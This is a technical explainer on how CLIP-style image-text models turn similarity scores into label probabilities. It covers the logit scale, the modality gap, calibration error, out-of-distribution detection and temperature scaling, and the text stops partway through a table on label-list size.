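# Calibration and out-of-distribution detection in contrastive image-text models such as CLIP

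## How CLIP turns similarity scores into label probabilities

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that represents images and text as points in one shared space, so that a picture lies near the words that describe it. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It is the best-known contrastive image-text model. These models have an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that matching images and captions get similar representations. Engineers use them to search picture collections with words and as the visual component of multimodal language models. They can also sort images into categories for which they have had no specific training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user lists candidate labels, and the software returns the one whose text lies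 closest to the picture.

CLIP gives each candidate label a number between 0 and 1. The numbers add up to 1, so they look like probabilities, and a user might accept any label that gets 0.95 and send any that gets 0.5 to a person for checking. Whether that is sensible depends on how CLIP computes the numbers.

### Two encoders, one space

The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, with 512 entries in the mid-sized CLIP-B/16 and 768 in the larger CLIP-L/14. The text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding with the same number of entries. The software then rescales every embedding to length 1, so that only its direction carries information. It measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions.

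OpenAI trained the encoders on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, in batches of 32,768. Within a batch, training compares every image with every caption, which makes about a billion comparisons, and only 32,768 of them are true pairs. Each image then poses a multiple-choice question: which of these captions is mine? For image x with its own caption y, the training objective raises

exp(x·y / τ) / Σⱼ exp(x·yⱼ / τ),

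where the sum runs over all captions in the batch. A mirror-image term asks which image belongs to each caption. The divisor τ is the temperature, and its inverse, 1/τ, is the logit scale. Training adjusts the scale along with the encoders' weights. OpenAI capped it at 100, and CLIP finished training at that value, a τ of 0.01.

### From cosines to probabilities

Zero-shot classification repeats CLIP's training task of matching an image to one of several texts, but the texts are made from candidate labels, such as "dog", "cat" and "horse". Captions on the web are seldom single words, so the user first puts each label into a prompt template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder embeds the three sentences, the image encoder embeds the image, and the software computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each text embedding. It multiplies each similarity by the logit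 scale to get a logit, then applies the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The highest resulting probability is the model's confidence.

| Label | Cosine | Logit at scale 100 | Probability at scale 100 | Probability at scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.28 | 28 | 0.950 | 0.343 |
| cat | 0.25 | 25 | 0.047 | 0.333 |
| horse | 0.22 | 22 | 0.002 | 0.323 |

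The last two columns use the same picture and cosines, and "dog" wins in both, but its lead is large in one and slight in the other. The 0.95 depends at least as much on the scale as on the picture. At scale 100, a difference of 0.03 between two cosines becomes a difference of 3 between logits, which the exponential turns into odds of about 20 to 1. At scale 1, the same difference gives odds of 1.03 to 1.

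The probabilities depend only on the differences between the cosines. Lowering all three by 0.10, to 0.18, 0.15 and 0.12, leaves the probabilities unchanged because the common factor cancels between numerator and denominator. A picture that doesn't closely resemble any of the labels can therefore get the same 0.95 probability as a clear photograph of a dog, provided it resembles "dog" a little more than the other labels. The softmax also divides all the probability among the labels it is given, so adding or removing a label changes the probabilities even when the picture stays the same.

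Another reason for caution is that these probabilities come from a different comparison than the one used in training. In training, the softmax compared the right caption with 32,767 others from the web, and the objective pushed it towards calibrated probabilities for that comparison. Here it compares "dog" with two short sentences that a user made up, and nothing in the procedure guarantees calibrated probabilities.

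### Why a good match can have a cosine of 0.28

In CLIP, a cosine of 0.28 between an image and a caption can indicate a good match, even though it corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, and called this separation the modality gap. When they embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions on a sphere of radius 1, the average image embedding and the average text embedding were 0.82 apart. Each group is also tightly bunched. Among embeddings from CLIP's vision transformer, the average cosine between two pictures was 0.47, although most such pairs are unrelated. Two unrelated photographs can therefore score well above a photograph and its correct caption.

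Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the encoders' random initial weights. The outputs of a deep network with random weights fall within a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights produce different cones. Training then does little to merge the cones, because the contrastive objective depends on whether the right caption scores higher than the wrong ones and hardly at all on how close the right caption is to the image in absolute terms. Other researchers disagree about the cause, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations that include the loss function, mismatched pairs, the temperature, too little training, and captions that carry less information than the pictures.

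The dispute matters less for classification than one might expect. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) points out that matching pairs still have higher cosines than non-matching pairs, though far from 1, which is enough to rank captions correctly. It is also unclear whether the gap should be removed. Liang and colleagues improved zero-shot accuracy in some cases by widening it, while *Decipher the Modality Gap* cites experiments in which narrowing it after training made results worse. The gap does matter when setting thresholds, since a rule that accepts a label only when its cosine exceeds 0.5 may well reject every correct label in the collection.

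### Scoring each pair separately

*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaced the multiple-choice question with a separate yes-or-no question, for every combination of an image and a caption in the batch, about whether the two belong together. Its model, SigLIP, computes the logit as t·cosine + b, where t is a logit scale as before and b is a learned bias. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−logit)) then turns the logit into a number between 0 and 1 without reference to any other caption.

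Zhai and colleagues added the bias b because nearly every image-text pair in a batch is a mismatch. They started training with t = 10 and b = −10, which gives a pair with cosine similarity 0 an initial match probability of about 0.00005. This is close to the true share of matches in a batch of 32,768, which is about 0.00003. They chose the sigmoid mostly for efficiency, since it needs no sum over the whole batch. It also gave better accuracy than the softmax at batch sizes below about 16,000, but the advantage shrank as batches grew.

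The sigmoid can preserve the overall level of the cosines, which the softmax discards. With an illustrative scale of 100 and bias of −27, the sigmoid turns the three cosines from the table into 0.73 for "dog", 0.12 for "cat" and 0.007 for "horse", which need not add up to 1. If all three cosines fall by 0.10, every label drops to about 0.0001 or less, while the softmax would still give "dog" 0.95. SigLIP users seldom see this difference. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that zero-shot classification with SigLIP typically applies a softmax over the candidate labels anyway. The bias is the same for every label, so it cancels, and the resulting probabilities, like CLIP's, don't change when all the cosines shift by the same amount.

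Both designs have successors:

- SigLIP 2, which Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, describe, keeps the sigmoid loss and adds training on caption writing and on image-only tasks. Its data comprise 10 billion images with text in 109 languages. On ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 categories, the B/16 model reaches 78.2% zero-shot accuracy, against 68.3% for the original CLIP of the same size.
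- MetaCLIP 2 stays deliberately close to OpenAI's architecture and changes the data. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, trained it from scratch on image-text pairs from around the world, using concept lists in more than 300 languages, and the larger H/14 model reached 81.3%.
- *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that contrastive image-text training alone, with a better recipe, yields strong general-purpose embeddings, though the best of them lie in the middle layers of the network.

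Current encoders are more accurate but still have a modality gap, so a low cosine similarity remains normal for a well-matched image and text. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) found that the difference between image-text and image-image similarities is nearly identical in SigLIP and SigLIP 2, even though SigLIP 2 adds a training objective that compares images with images.

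### Is the confidence right on average?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so a single prediction can't show whether a model is calibrated.

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident in bins that fall below the diagonal, for example where predictions with confidence around 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, and underconfident in bins above it. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, used ten bins of equal width, which is common practice.

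Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a test has 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are right, a gap of 0.10. The other forty have confidence 0.6, and 26 of those (65%) are right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%. Lower is better, but a model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for telling good predictions from bad ones. For example, a model that gave every picture a confidence of 0.7 and was right on 70% of them would have an ECE of zero.

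### Does the score drop when no label fits?

Calibration in this sense assumes that one of the labels is correct. Given a photograph of a tree, the dog-cat-horse classifier must still return one of its three labels. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines an image as in-distribution (ID) if one of the task's candidate labels is correct for it, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if none is.

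Here, an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) when none of the user's labels describes it, whereas in much of machine learning the term means unlike the training data. CLIP's 400 million training pairs surely include plenty of wolves, but a photograph of a wolf is OOD when the labels are "dog", "cat" and "horse". It becomes in-distribution (ID) if the user adds "wolf" to the list, even though the photograph and the encoders stay the same.

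An OOD detector gives every image a score, such as the confidence itself, and rejects images that score below a threshold. Two common measures of its quality are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. If three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3, the ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower values are better. If 95 of 100 ID images score above 0.4, and so do 30 of 100 OOD images, the FPR95 is 30%. FPR95 is often the harsher measure, because accepting 95% of ID images requires a threshold low enough to include difficult ones, such as a badly lit dog or a cat half hidden behind a sofa.

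A model can do well on calibration and badly on detection, or the reverse, because the detection metrics AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence leaves both metrics unchanged but makes a well-calibrated model underconfident. For example, Ming and colleagues' detector uses the highest softmax probability with τ set to 1, and on ImageNet it reached an average AUROC of 91.49% against four collections of OOD images. With 1,000 labels and τ at 1, even a label whose cosine similarity is 0.2 higher than all the others gets a probability of only about 0.001. CLIP is right on roughly 70% of ImageNet images, so these probabilities are far too low as confidences, even though they rank images well.

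The opposite failure, good calibration with poor OOD detection, is more dangerous because the good calibration result can hide it. Researchers normally compute ECE only on images whose correct label is on the list, which excludes OOD images. Levine and colleagues measured an ECE of 3.67%, averaged over three datasets, for an openly trained CLIP of size H/14, a modest error by the standards of the field. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested an open H/14 model on 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that, on close inspection, show none of the 1,000 classes. With the best of seven scores, its FPR95 was 72.5%. The largest SigLIP 2 model had an FPR95 of 71.8% on the same photographs, while classifying 88.6% of the ID images correctly. These photographs are unusually hard, since many show close relatives of a listed class, and the ECE was measured on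 other datasets, but a user could not have predicted such poor OOD detection from a low ECE.

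## The logit scale and how well zero-shot confidence is calibrated

In the dog-cat-horse example, "dog" gets a probability of 0.95 at CLIP's scale of 100. It would get 0.87 at a scale of 67 and 0.998 at a scale of 200. Whether the scale that CLIP learned from captions gives sensible confidences for a handful of labels depends on what the similarities would represent if the training loss were fully minimized, and on how close real models come to that.

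### The contrastive loss and its scale

Take a batch of N image-caption pairs. Write cᵢⱼ for the cosine between image i and caption j, and s for the logit scale. CLIP's loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s·cᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s·cᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(s·cᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s·cⱼᵢ) ) ].

The first logarithm covers the choice among captions, and the second covers the choice among images. Swapping the roles of images and captions leaves the sum unchanged, so researchers call the loss symmetric. A perfect model would have a loss of 0, while a model that gave every candidate the same probability would have a loss of ln N, or about 10.4 for OpenAI's batches of 32,768.

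Without a scale, the loss could never get near 0, because cosines only range from −1 to 1. Suppose s were 1, the right caption had a cosine of 1 and every other caption had a cosine of −1. The right caption would get a probability of only about 0.0002, because the small terms for the 32,767 other captions add up, and the loss would be 8.4. With s at 100, the right caption gets a probability of 0.99 if its cosine is 0.15 higher than every other caption's.

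Gradient descent moves s according to the slope of the loss. For one image, the slope with respect to s is

Σⱼ pᵢⱼ·cᵢⱼ − cᵢᵢ,

where pᵢⱼ is the softmax probability of caption j. The sum is an average of the cosines, weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns. If the true caption's cosine lies above this average, a larger scale lowers the loss. If it lies below, because a wrong caption has a higher cosine and has taken most of the probability, a smaller scale lowers the loss. Over many images the two cases balance at some value of s, and at that value the model is on average neither too sure nor too unsure of its choices among captions.

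Radford and colleagues trained the logarithm of the scale, which keeps the scale positive. They started τ at 0.07, a scale of about 14, and capped the scale at 100 because larger values made training unstable. Since CLIP finished at the cap, it probably never reached the balance point, and a larger scale would have lowered the loss on its training batches.

Small models finish training with lower logit scales. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) paired five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) with six text encoders (3 to 145 million) and trained every combination separately on two public caption collections, of 2.9 million and 10.9 million pairs. The 60 models finished with scales between 57.0 and 92.0. If one caption's cosine similarity to an image is 0.03 higher than another's, the odds in its favor are 5.5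 to 1 at a scale of 57.0 and 16 to 1 at 92.0. The spread of the cosines also differs between models, so the scale alone doesn't determine which model is more confident.

On the larger collection, the scale mostly rose with the size of the text encoder. With the smallest image encoder, it rose from 71.1 to 92.0. Char and colleagues also held out 24,576 pairs and retrained three of the image encoders, each with its best text encoder and again with the largest one. In all three cases, the largest text encoder led to a higher scale and a higher loss on the held-out pairs. For the smallest image encoder, it raised the scale from 82.4 to 91.7 and the loss from 2.42 to 3.05. Yet the models with the largest text encoder ranked the right caption first more often.

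Ranking doesn't depend on the scale, but the loss does, and confident mistakes increase it sharply. The natural explanation is that the scale learned in training suited pairs the model had partly memorized but was too high for pairs it had not seen. A few very bad misses could also produce this pattern, and the experiment measured loss and recall, not ECE. The effect of stronger regularization is consistent with the first explanation, though. Char and colleagues doubled the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) on an oversized text encoder, but did not apply weight decay to the scale itself. The scale of one model fell from 87.9 to 81.7, and its average zero-shot performance rose from 37.0% to 39.3%.

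### What the similarities mean at the optimum

If the encoders could produce any pattern of similarities and training pairs were unlimited, the similarities that minimize the loss would have an exact meaning, which we can derive with a short calculation.

Take an image x and the N captions in its batch. One caption is the image's partner, and comes from p(y | x), the distribution of captions for this image. The other N − 1 belong to unrelated images, so they come from p(y), the distribution of captions in general. Before anyone looks at the captions, each is equally likely to be the partner. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption j is the partner is

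p(yⱼ | x) · ∏ₖ≠ⱼ p(yₖ) / Σₘ [ p(yₘ | x) · ∏ₖ≠ₘ p(yₖ) ].

Dividing the top and the bottom by the product of all the p(yₖ) simplifies this to

r(x, yⱼ) / Σₘ r(x, yₘ), with r(x, y) = p(y | x) / p(y) = p(x, y) / ( p(x)·p(y) ).

The ratio r is how often an image x and a caption occur together, divided by how often they would occur together by chance. If a caption accompanies one in 10,000 web images but one in 100 of those that look like x, then r is 100.

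A logarithmic loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. CLIP's softmax has the same form as the expression above, with exp(s·c) in the place of r, so the two agree when exp(s·c) is proportional to r. The factor of proportionality may differ from image to image, because it cancels within one image's softmax. The mirror-image half of the loss leads to the same result with a factor that may differ from caption to caption. Both can hold only if the factor is the same everywhere, so

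s·c(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x)·p(y) ) ] + constant.

The constant can take any value, but in practice it must be large. If a logit of 28 were the log ratio itself, the picture would make the caption over a trillion times more likely. Differences between logits are still meaningful. For an ideal model, the lead of 3 for "dog" over "cat" would mean that the picture multiplies the frequency of "A photo of a dog." by a factor 20 times as large as it does for "A photo of a cat."

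The ratio r divides by p(y), which removes the effect of how often each caption appears on the web, so an ideal CLIP would not favour "dog" over "okapi" merely because people write about dogs more often. The ideal similarities are also the same whether the batch holds 100 captions or 32,768.

Classification needs only the image-to-caption half of the loss, because a factor that depends only on the image cancels when comparing labels for the same image. The caption-to-image half makes scores comparable across images, which matters for a detector that applies one threshold to every image.

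### When the softmax is a true posterior

What the user wants is the probability that label k is correct for this picture. If πₖ is the share of pictures in the task that belong to class k, Bayes' rule gives

P(k | x) = πₖ·p(x | k) / Σₘ πₘ·p(x | m).

An ideal CLIP's softmax over the prompts t₁, t₂ and so on gives

p(x | tₖ) / Σₘ p(x | tₘ),

because r(x, t) also equals p(x | t) / p(x), and p(x) cancels. The two expressions agree under three conditions, apart from the assumption that the model is ideal.

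1. The classes are equally common, so that the πₖ cancel.
2. The prompts behave like captions: the pictures that people on the web caption "A photo of a dog." look like the dogs in the user's task, so that p(x | tₖ) equals p(x | k).
3. Exactly one label on the list is correct.

Real tasks violate all three. If cats outnumber dogs 20 to 1 in a shelter's archive, CLIP's odds of 20 to 1 for "dog" have to be multiplied by prior odds of 1 to 20, so the correct probability is 0.5, not 0.95. A user who knows the class frequencies πₖ can make this correction by adding log πₖ to each logit. Changing the scale cannot correct the error, because it only stretches or shrinks the lead of "dog", regardless of which animal is more common.

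The second condition fails when the task's pictures are unlike captioned photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard tests with 10 and 100 classes, consist of thumbnails 32 pixels wide, which hardly anyone captions. The condition also fails when the prompts are unlike real captions. People seldom write "A photo of a dog." under a picture of their dog, and those who do may be posting a different kind of picture. The third condition fails when a picture doesn't have exactly one correct label. If the labels are "dog" and "cat", a picture of both animals has two correct labels whose probabilities can't sum to more than 1, and a picture of a tree has no correct label.

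The ideal model is a strong assumption, because an embedding of 512 numbers can't reproduce every log ratio between hundreds of millions of images and captions. The real similarities therefore contain errors, and the scale that suits them depends on which captions are being compared. In a batch of 32,768 random captions, nearly all the competitors for a beagle picture are about something else, such as kitchens or football matches. The model separates these easily, and training on such large batches favours a scale that pushes the probabilities of tens of thousands of irrelevant captions towards zero. When the task is to identify the dog's breed, all the competitors are close, so the same errors are large compared with the true differences. A scale that is right on average over random captions may then turn a small error into a confident wrong answer. The model can also be underconfident,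 when a task's labels are easier to tell apart than the typical hard competitor in a batch. Researchers have had to measure which effect is larger, because theory doesn't determine it.

### Is CLIP calibrated?

Matthias Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021 that CLIP models were well calibrated for their accuracy. Later papers repeat this as settled, and Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, trace CLIP's reputation for good calibration to that report. But Minderer's group worked mainly with OpenAI's own models, which were trained on a private dataset called WebImageText (WIT).

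Two years later, Levine and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with other models. They tested nine openly trained models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN397, a dataset of 397 kinds of scene, with prompts suited to each. Averaged over the three datasets, the ECE ranged from 3.17% for an L/14 to 26.69% for a ResNet-50, an older convolutional design. The training data seem to matter a great deal. The two ResNet-50 models, trained on about 12 and 15 million pairs, had errors of nearly 27%. The seven vision transformers were trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B, public web collections of 400 million and 2 billion pairs, and none had an error above 7%. But no transformer was trained on the small collections and no ResNet on the large ones, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. Comparing transformers of the same size gives clearer evidence. For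 each of the three sizes tested with both LAION training sets, the larger set gave the lower error. For L/14, the error fell from 6.68% to 3.17%.

The broadest of these studies, by Tu and colleagues, compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ordinary ImageNet classifiers. It tested them on ImageNet and on six variants with the same kinds of objects, including sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs selected because they fool classifiers. The CLIP models' calibration varied with their training data, which suggests that CLIP's way of training does not produce good calibration by itself. Models trained on WIT and models trained on LAION fell into separate clusters, and those trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were worse calibrated than the ordinary classifiers. Models trained on different amounts of LAION also differed in calibration, even when their accuracy was similar.

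Much of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring different models. Minderer's finding holds for OpenAI's CLIP but not for every model with the same architecture and loss. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), an extended study of 84 zero-shot models, reports figures for L/14 models trained on different data. The accuracies are averages over ImageNet and its variants, and the last column gives the error after temperature scaling.

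| Training data for the L/14 model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 68% | 17% | 6% |
| LAION-2B | 72% | 11% | 4% |
| MetaCLIP-400M (balanced by topic) | 76% | 9% | 6% |
| DFN-2B (filtered by a trained network) | 78% | 7% | 4% |
| CommonPool-XL, unfiltered | 72% | 3% | 4% |
| CommonPool-XL, filtered by a CLIP model | 75% | 8% | 3% |

In the same study, OpenAI's L/14 had an accuracy of 72% and an ECE of 6%. LAION-2B and unfiltered CommonPool-XL produced equally accurate models, but one had nearly four times the ECE of the other. Filtering CommonPool raised accuracy by three points and more than doubled the ECE, so data that improves accuracy doesn't reliably improve calibration. More data doesn't reliably improve it either. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B lowered the L/14's ECE but left the smaller B/16's at 13%.

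These studies compare finished models, most of them trained by other groups. The models differ in more than their data, for instance in their training recipes, and nobody has varied the data across the whole range while holding everything else fixed. "Training data and quantity" therefore best describes how the models group and is a plausible cause, but the studies don't explain why some datasets lead to overconfidence and others don't. The learned logit scale would be a good place to look for an explanation.

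Measured calibration depends nearly as much on the test set as on the model. Levine and colleagues, who tested on thumbnails and scenes, measured an ECE of 3.17% for an L/14 trained on LAION-2B and 6.68% for one trained on LAION-400M. Tu and colleagues, who used difficult variants of ImageNet, measured 11% and 17% respectively. A reported ECE is therefore incomplete without the test set, and users whose images are more unusual than the test images should expect a higher ECE.

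### Correcting confidence with one number

Most of the error in the table disappears after temperature scaling, a method that Chuan Guo and colleagues made standard for image classifiers in 2017. It divides every logit by a single fitted temperature T, and finding T takes four steps:

1. Collect images whose correct labels are known, and which the model did not train on.
2. Compute the logits for each image once. The encoders stay frozen.
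3. Find the T that minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the softmax of logits/T gives to the correct label.
4. Divide by this T from then on.

Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as replacing the scale of 100 with 100/T. Step 3 uses the same calculation that sets the logit scale in training, but with labelled images and a list of classes in place of the captions in a batch. Temperature scaling therefore refits a temperature that training had already fitted to a different task.

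With T = 1.5, the logits in the example become 18.7, 16.7 and 14.7. The lead of "dog" over "cat" shrinks from 3 to 2, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. "Dog" still has the highest probability, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes their order. Temperature scaling therefore has no effect on accuracy. However, a user who accepts only predictions above 0.9 would now send this picture to a person.

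The drawback is step 1, as people use CLIP zero-shot because they have no labelled images for their task. Levine and colleagues therefore fitted T once on ImageNet, with the prompt "a photo of {}", and kept it for every other dataset and prompt. Each combination of architecture and training data gets its own T, which the model's developer could publish with the weights. The table gives the average ECE on their three test sets without correction, with the ImageNet T, and with a T fitted to labels from the task itself.

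| Model and training data | Uncorrected | T from ImageNet | T from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16, LAION-400M | 6.34% | 2.22% | 0.91% |
| B/16, LAION-2B | 4.65% | 2.96% | 0.98% |
| L/14, LAION-400M | 6.68% | 1.36% | 0.72% |
| L/14, LAION-2B | 3.17% | 2.38% | 0.85% |
| ResNet-50, 15 million Flickr pairs | 26.69% | 7.60% | 2.61% |
| ResNet-50, Conceptual 12M | 26.56% | 6.18% | 3.31% |

The borrowed T reduced calibration error in every model that Levine and colleagues tried, most in the worst-calibrated models and by only a quarter in the best. For the two models whose curves they plotted, the ECE was lowest near T = 1.55 and near T = 1.35. These values barely changed across prompts or datasets, even though the label lists ranged from 10 to 1,000 entries. Both values are above 1, so both models had been overconfident. These temperatures would lower the 0.95 in the example to 0.86 and 0.89,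 respectively.

A T fitted on labelled data from the task still does clearly better, with a calibration error of about 0.9% for B/16, against 2.2% with the borrowed T. Whether the improvement justifies collecting labels depends on the use. An average gap of two points between confidence and accuracy hardly matters for sorting holiday photographs. The labels would also show whether the borrowed T fits the task poorly.

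In their first study, Tu and colleagues fitted T on half of ImageNet's validation images and then applied it to the variants. Earlier research on ordinary classifiers had found that a temperature fitted on familiar images often fails on unfamiliar ones. For the CLIP models, the fitted temperature still improved calibration on the variants, even on the photographs selected to fool classifiers, where the other models showed no clear gain. After correction, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy.

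Among the L/14 models in the extended study's table, ECE ranged from 3% to 17% before correction and from 3% to 6% after it. The differences in calibration between these models therefore come mostly from a wrong scale, which dividing the logits by T corrects, and only to a small extent from differences in how well confidence tracks accuracy. However, the correction made the best-calibrated model slightly worse, raising its ECE from 3% to 4%, and raised that of OpenAI's B/16 from 5% to 6%. When the scale is already about right for the user's images, a T fitted on ImageNet can add error.

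*How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2025) studies federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. It also plots the ECE of an untuned CLIP-B/16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at different temperatures. ECE improved near T = 0.5 and worsened quickly as T rose. A T below 1 raises confidence (in the example, T = 0.5 turns 0.95 into 0.998), so this model had been underconfident. Levine and colleagues, however, found T above 1 for the same two datasets.

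The most likely explanation is again that the models differ. Levine and colleagues tested models trained on public collections, whereas Singha and colleagues describe theirs simply as CLIP, which usually means OpenAI's weights. The way Singha and colleagues compute the error may also have contributed. They calculate ECE for each client, with up to 100 clients per dataset, and then average. A client with few test images has very few in most confidence bins, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. Lowering T moves most predictions into the top bin, where the larger number of images reduces these chance gaps, and this could shift the lowest point of the curve towards smaller T. The plot is therefore good evidence that the best T can be below 1, but weaker evidence that it is 0.5.

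A temperature that works for one CLIP model can make another's calibration worse. A T of 1.5 corrects an overconfident model trained on LAION, for example, but would make an underconfident model even less confident. Fine-tuning also changes calibration, so a T fitted to the original model may not suit the fine-tuned version.

### Models with a sigmoid loss

SigLIP's loss judges each image-caption pair separately, and it is reasonable to ask whether a softmax over its scores means anything. In the ideal case it does. A batch of N pairs contains N true pairs and N(N − 1) mismatches, so the odds that a given image and caption belong together are r(x, y) / (N − 1). The sigmoid loss is lowest when the logit equals the logarithm of these odds:

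t·c(x, y) + b = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x)·p(y) ) ] − log(N − 1).

This is the same log ratio as for CLIP, but with the constant fixed. For a batch of 32,768, the constant is −10.4, close to SigLIP's starting bias of −10. The constant cancels in a softmax over labels, so an ideal SigLIP would give the same probabilities as an ideal CLIP. These would be the true posteriors under the same three conditions.

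The formula also implies that SigLIP's unadjusted sigmoid output will tend to understate the probability that a label is correct when a user supplies only a few plausible labels, even if the model is perfect. An output of 0.73 is the probability that an image and a caption belong together when only one comparison in 32,768 is a true pair. With three plausible labels, the share of true pairs is far higher.

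There are few calibration measurements on real sigmoid models. In Tu and colleagues' extended study, SigLIP-L/16 had an ECE of 7% before temperature scaling and 4% after it, compared with 6% and 5% for OpenAI's L/14, so the two are about equal. The paper describes SigLIP as weak on calibration in a summary table but as having low calibration error in the discussion, and the figures support the discussion.

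By contrast, Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, classified 285 photographs of people as sitting, standing, or walking or running, and state that a single temperature brings the confidence of CLIP and MetaCLIP 2 closer to accuracy but works less well for SigLIP. They argue that the sigmoid loss never makes captions compete, so its scores express how well a pair fits rather than the probability of a class. The derivation above shows that this explanation can't be true in general, because the optimal scores are the same under both losses, though trained models may fall short of that optimum in different ways.

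Their evidence is also inconclusive because they report no ECE values for any model. SigLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the three postures was between 31% and 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so no temperature could have made its scores informative. The other two models reached about 70% with the simplest prompts. Since SigLIP does well elsewhere, its low accuracy here suggests a problem with the prompts or the set-up.

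The more reliable figures cover the original SigLIP and MetaCLIP, but not SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 or Perception Encoder. More accurate encoders do not necessarily have more trustworthy confidence. The most accurate L-sized model in Tu and colleagues' comparison of training methods was ViTamin-L, whose image encoder combines convolutions with attention. It classified 79% of the images correctly, seven percentage points more than OpenAI's L/14, but its ECE was 21%, and temperature scaling reduced that only to 17%.

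## Why confidence changes with the labels on offer

A fitted temperature corrects the scale of the logits, but confidence also depends on which labels the user lists. With the same encoders and scale, one photograph can get a probability of 0.95 for "dog" with one list and 0.49 with another.

### Adding and removing a label

With logit scale s and cosines c₁ to c_K, the softmax gives label i the probability

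pᵢ = exp(s·cᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(s·cⱼ).

The other labels enter only through Z, which cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp( s·(cᵢ − cⱼ) ).

Adding a label adds a term to the softmax denominator Z, which multiplies every existing probability by 1 − p, where p is the new label's probability. The odds between any two existing labels therefore stay the same. If the new label gets 10%, every other probability falls by a tenth of its value.

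Suppose the user adds "puppy" to the labels "dog", "cat" and "horse", and the picture's cosine similarity with "puppy" is 0.28, the same as with "dog". "Dog" and "puppy" now each get a probability of 0.49, and "cat" drops from 0.047 to 0.024. The picture hasn't changed, and "dog" is still 20 times as probable as "cat", but under a rule that accepts only predictions above 0.9, the picture now goes to a person.

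Removing the correct label can have the opposite effect. Without "dog", the best remaining label is "cat", whose cosine of 0.25 is 0.03 above that of "horse". "Cat" now gets a confidence of 0.95, about the same as "dog" had, because "dog" led "cat" by the same 0.03. In general, the new confidence depends on how far the runner-up was ahead of the remaining labels.

Economists call the fixed odds "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and the property causes a known problem in models of how people choose transport. If a city paints half of its red buses blue and the model lists the two colours as separate options, the model predicts that some drivers will switch to the bus. Similarly, adding the label "puppy" lowers the probability of "cat" as well as "dog".

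Some of this dependence is justified. The softmax treats the listed classes as equally common, so adding "wolf" assumes that wolves appear as often as dogs. Confidence in "dog" should then fall for a picture that could show either animal. The drop is a mistake if the collection contains no wolves, or if the new label is a synonym for an existing one.

### From ten labels to a thousand

A long list can lower confidence even if no single label comes close to the best one. Suppose the best label leads each of the K − 1 others by the same gap Δ. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the best label's exponential gives, at scale 100,

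confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−100·Δ)).

A gap of Δ = 0.06 is realistic. For classes from CIFAR-100, *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured an average cosine of 0.26 between pictures and their correct labels, and 0.20 over all pairs of pictures and labels. At this gap, each rival has about 1/400 of the best label's weight. Nine such rivals barely reduce confidence in the best label, but 999 together have more weight than it does.

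| Number of labels | Confidence at scale 100 | Confidence after dividing by T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
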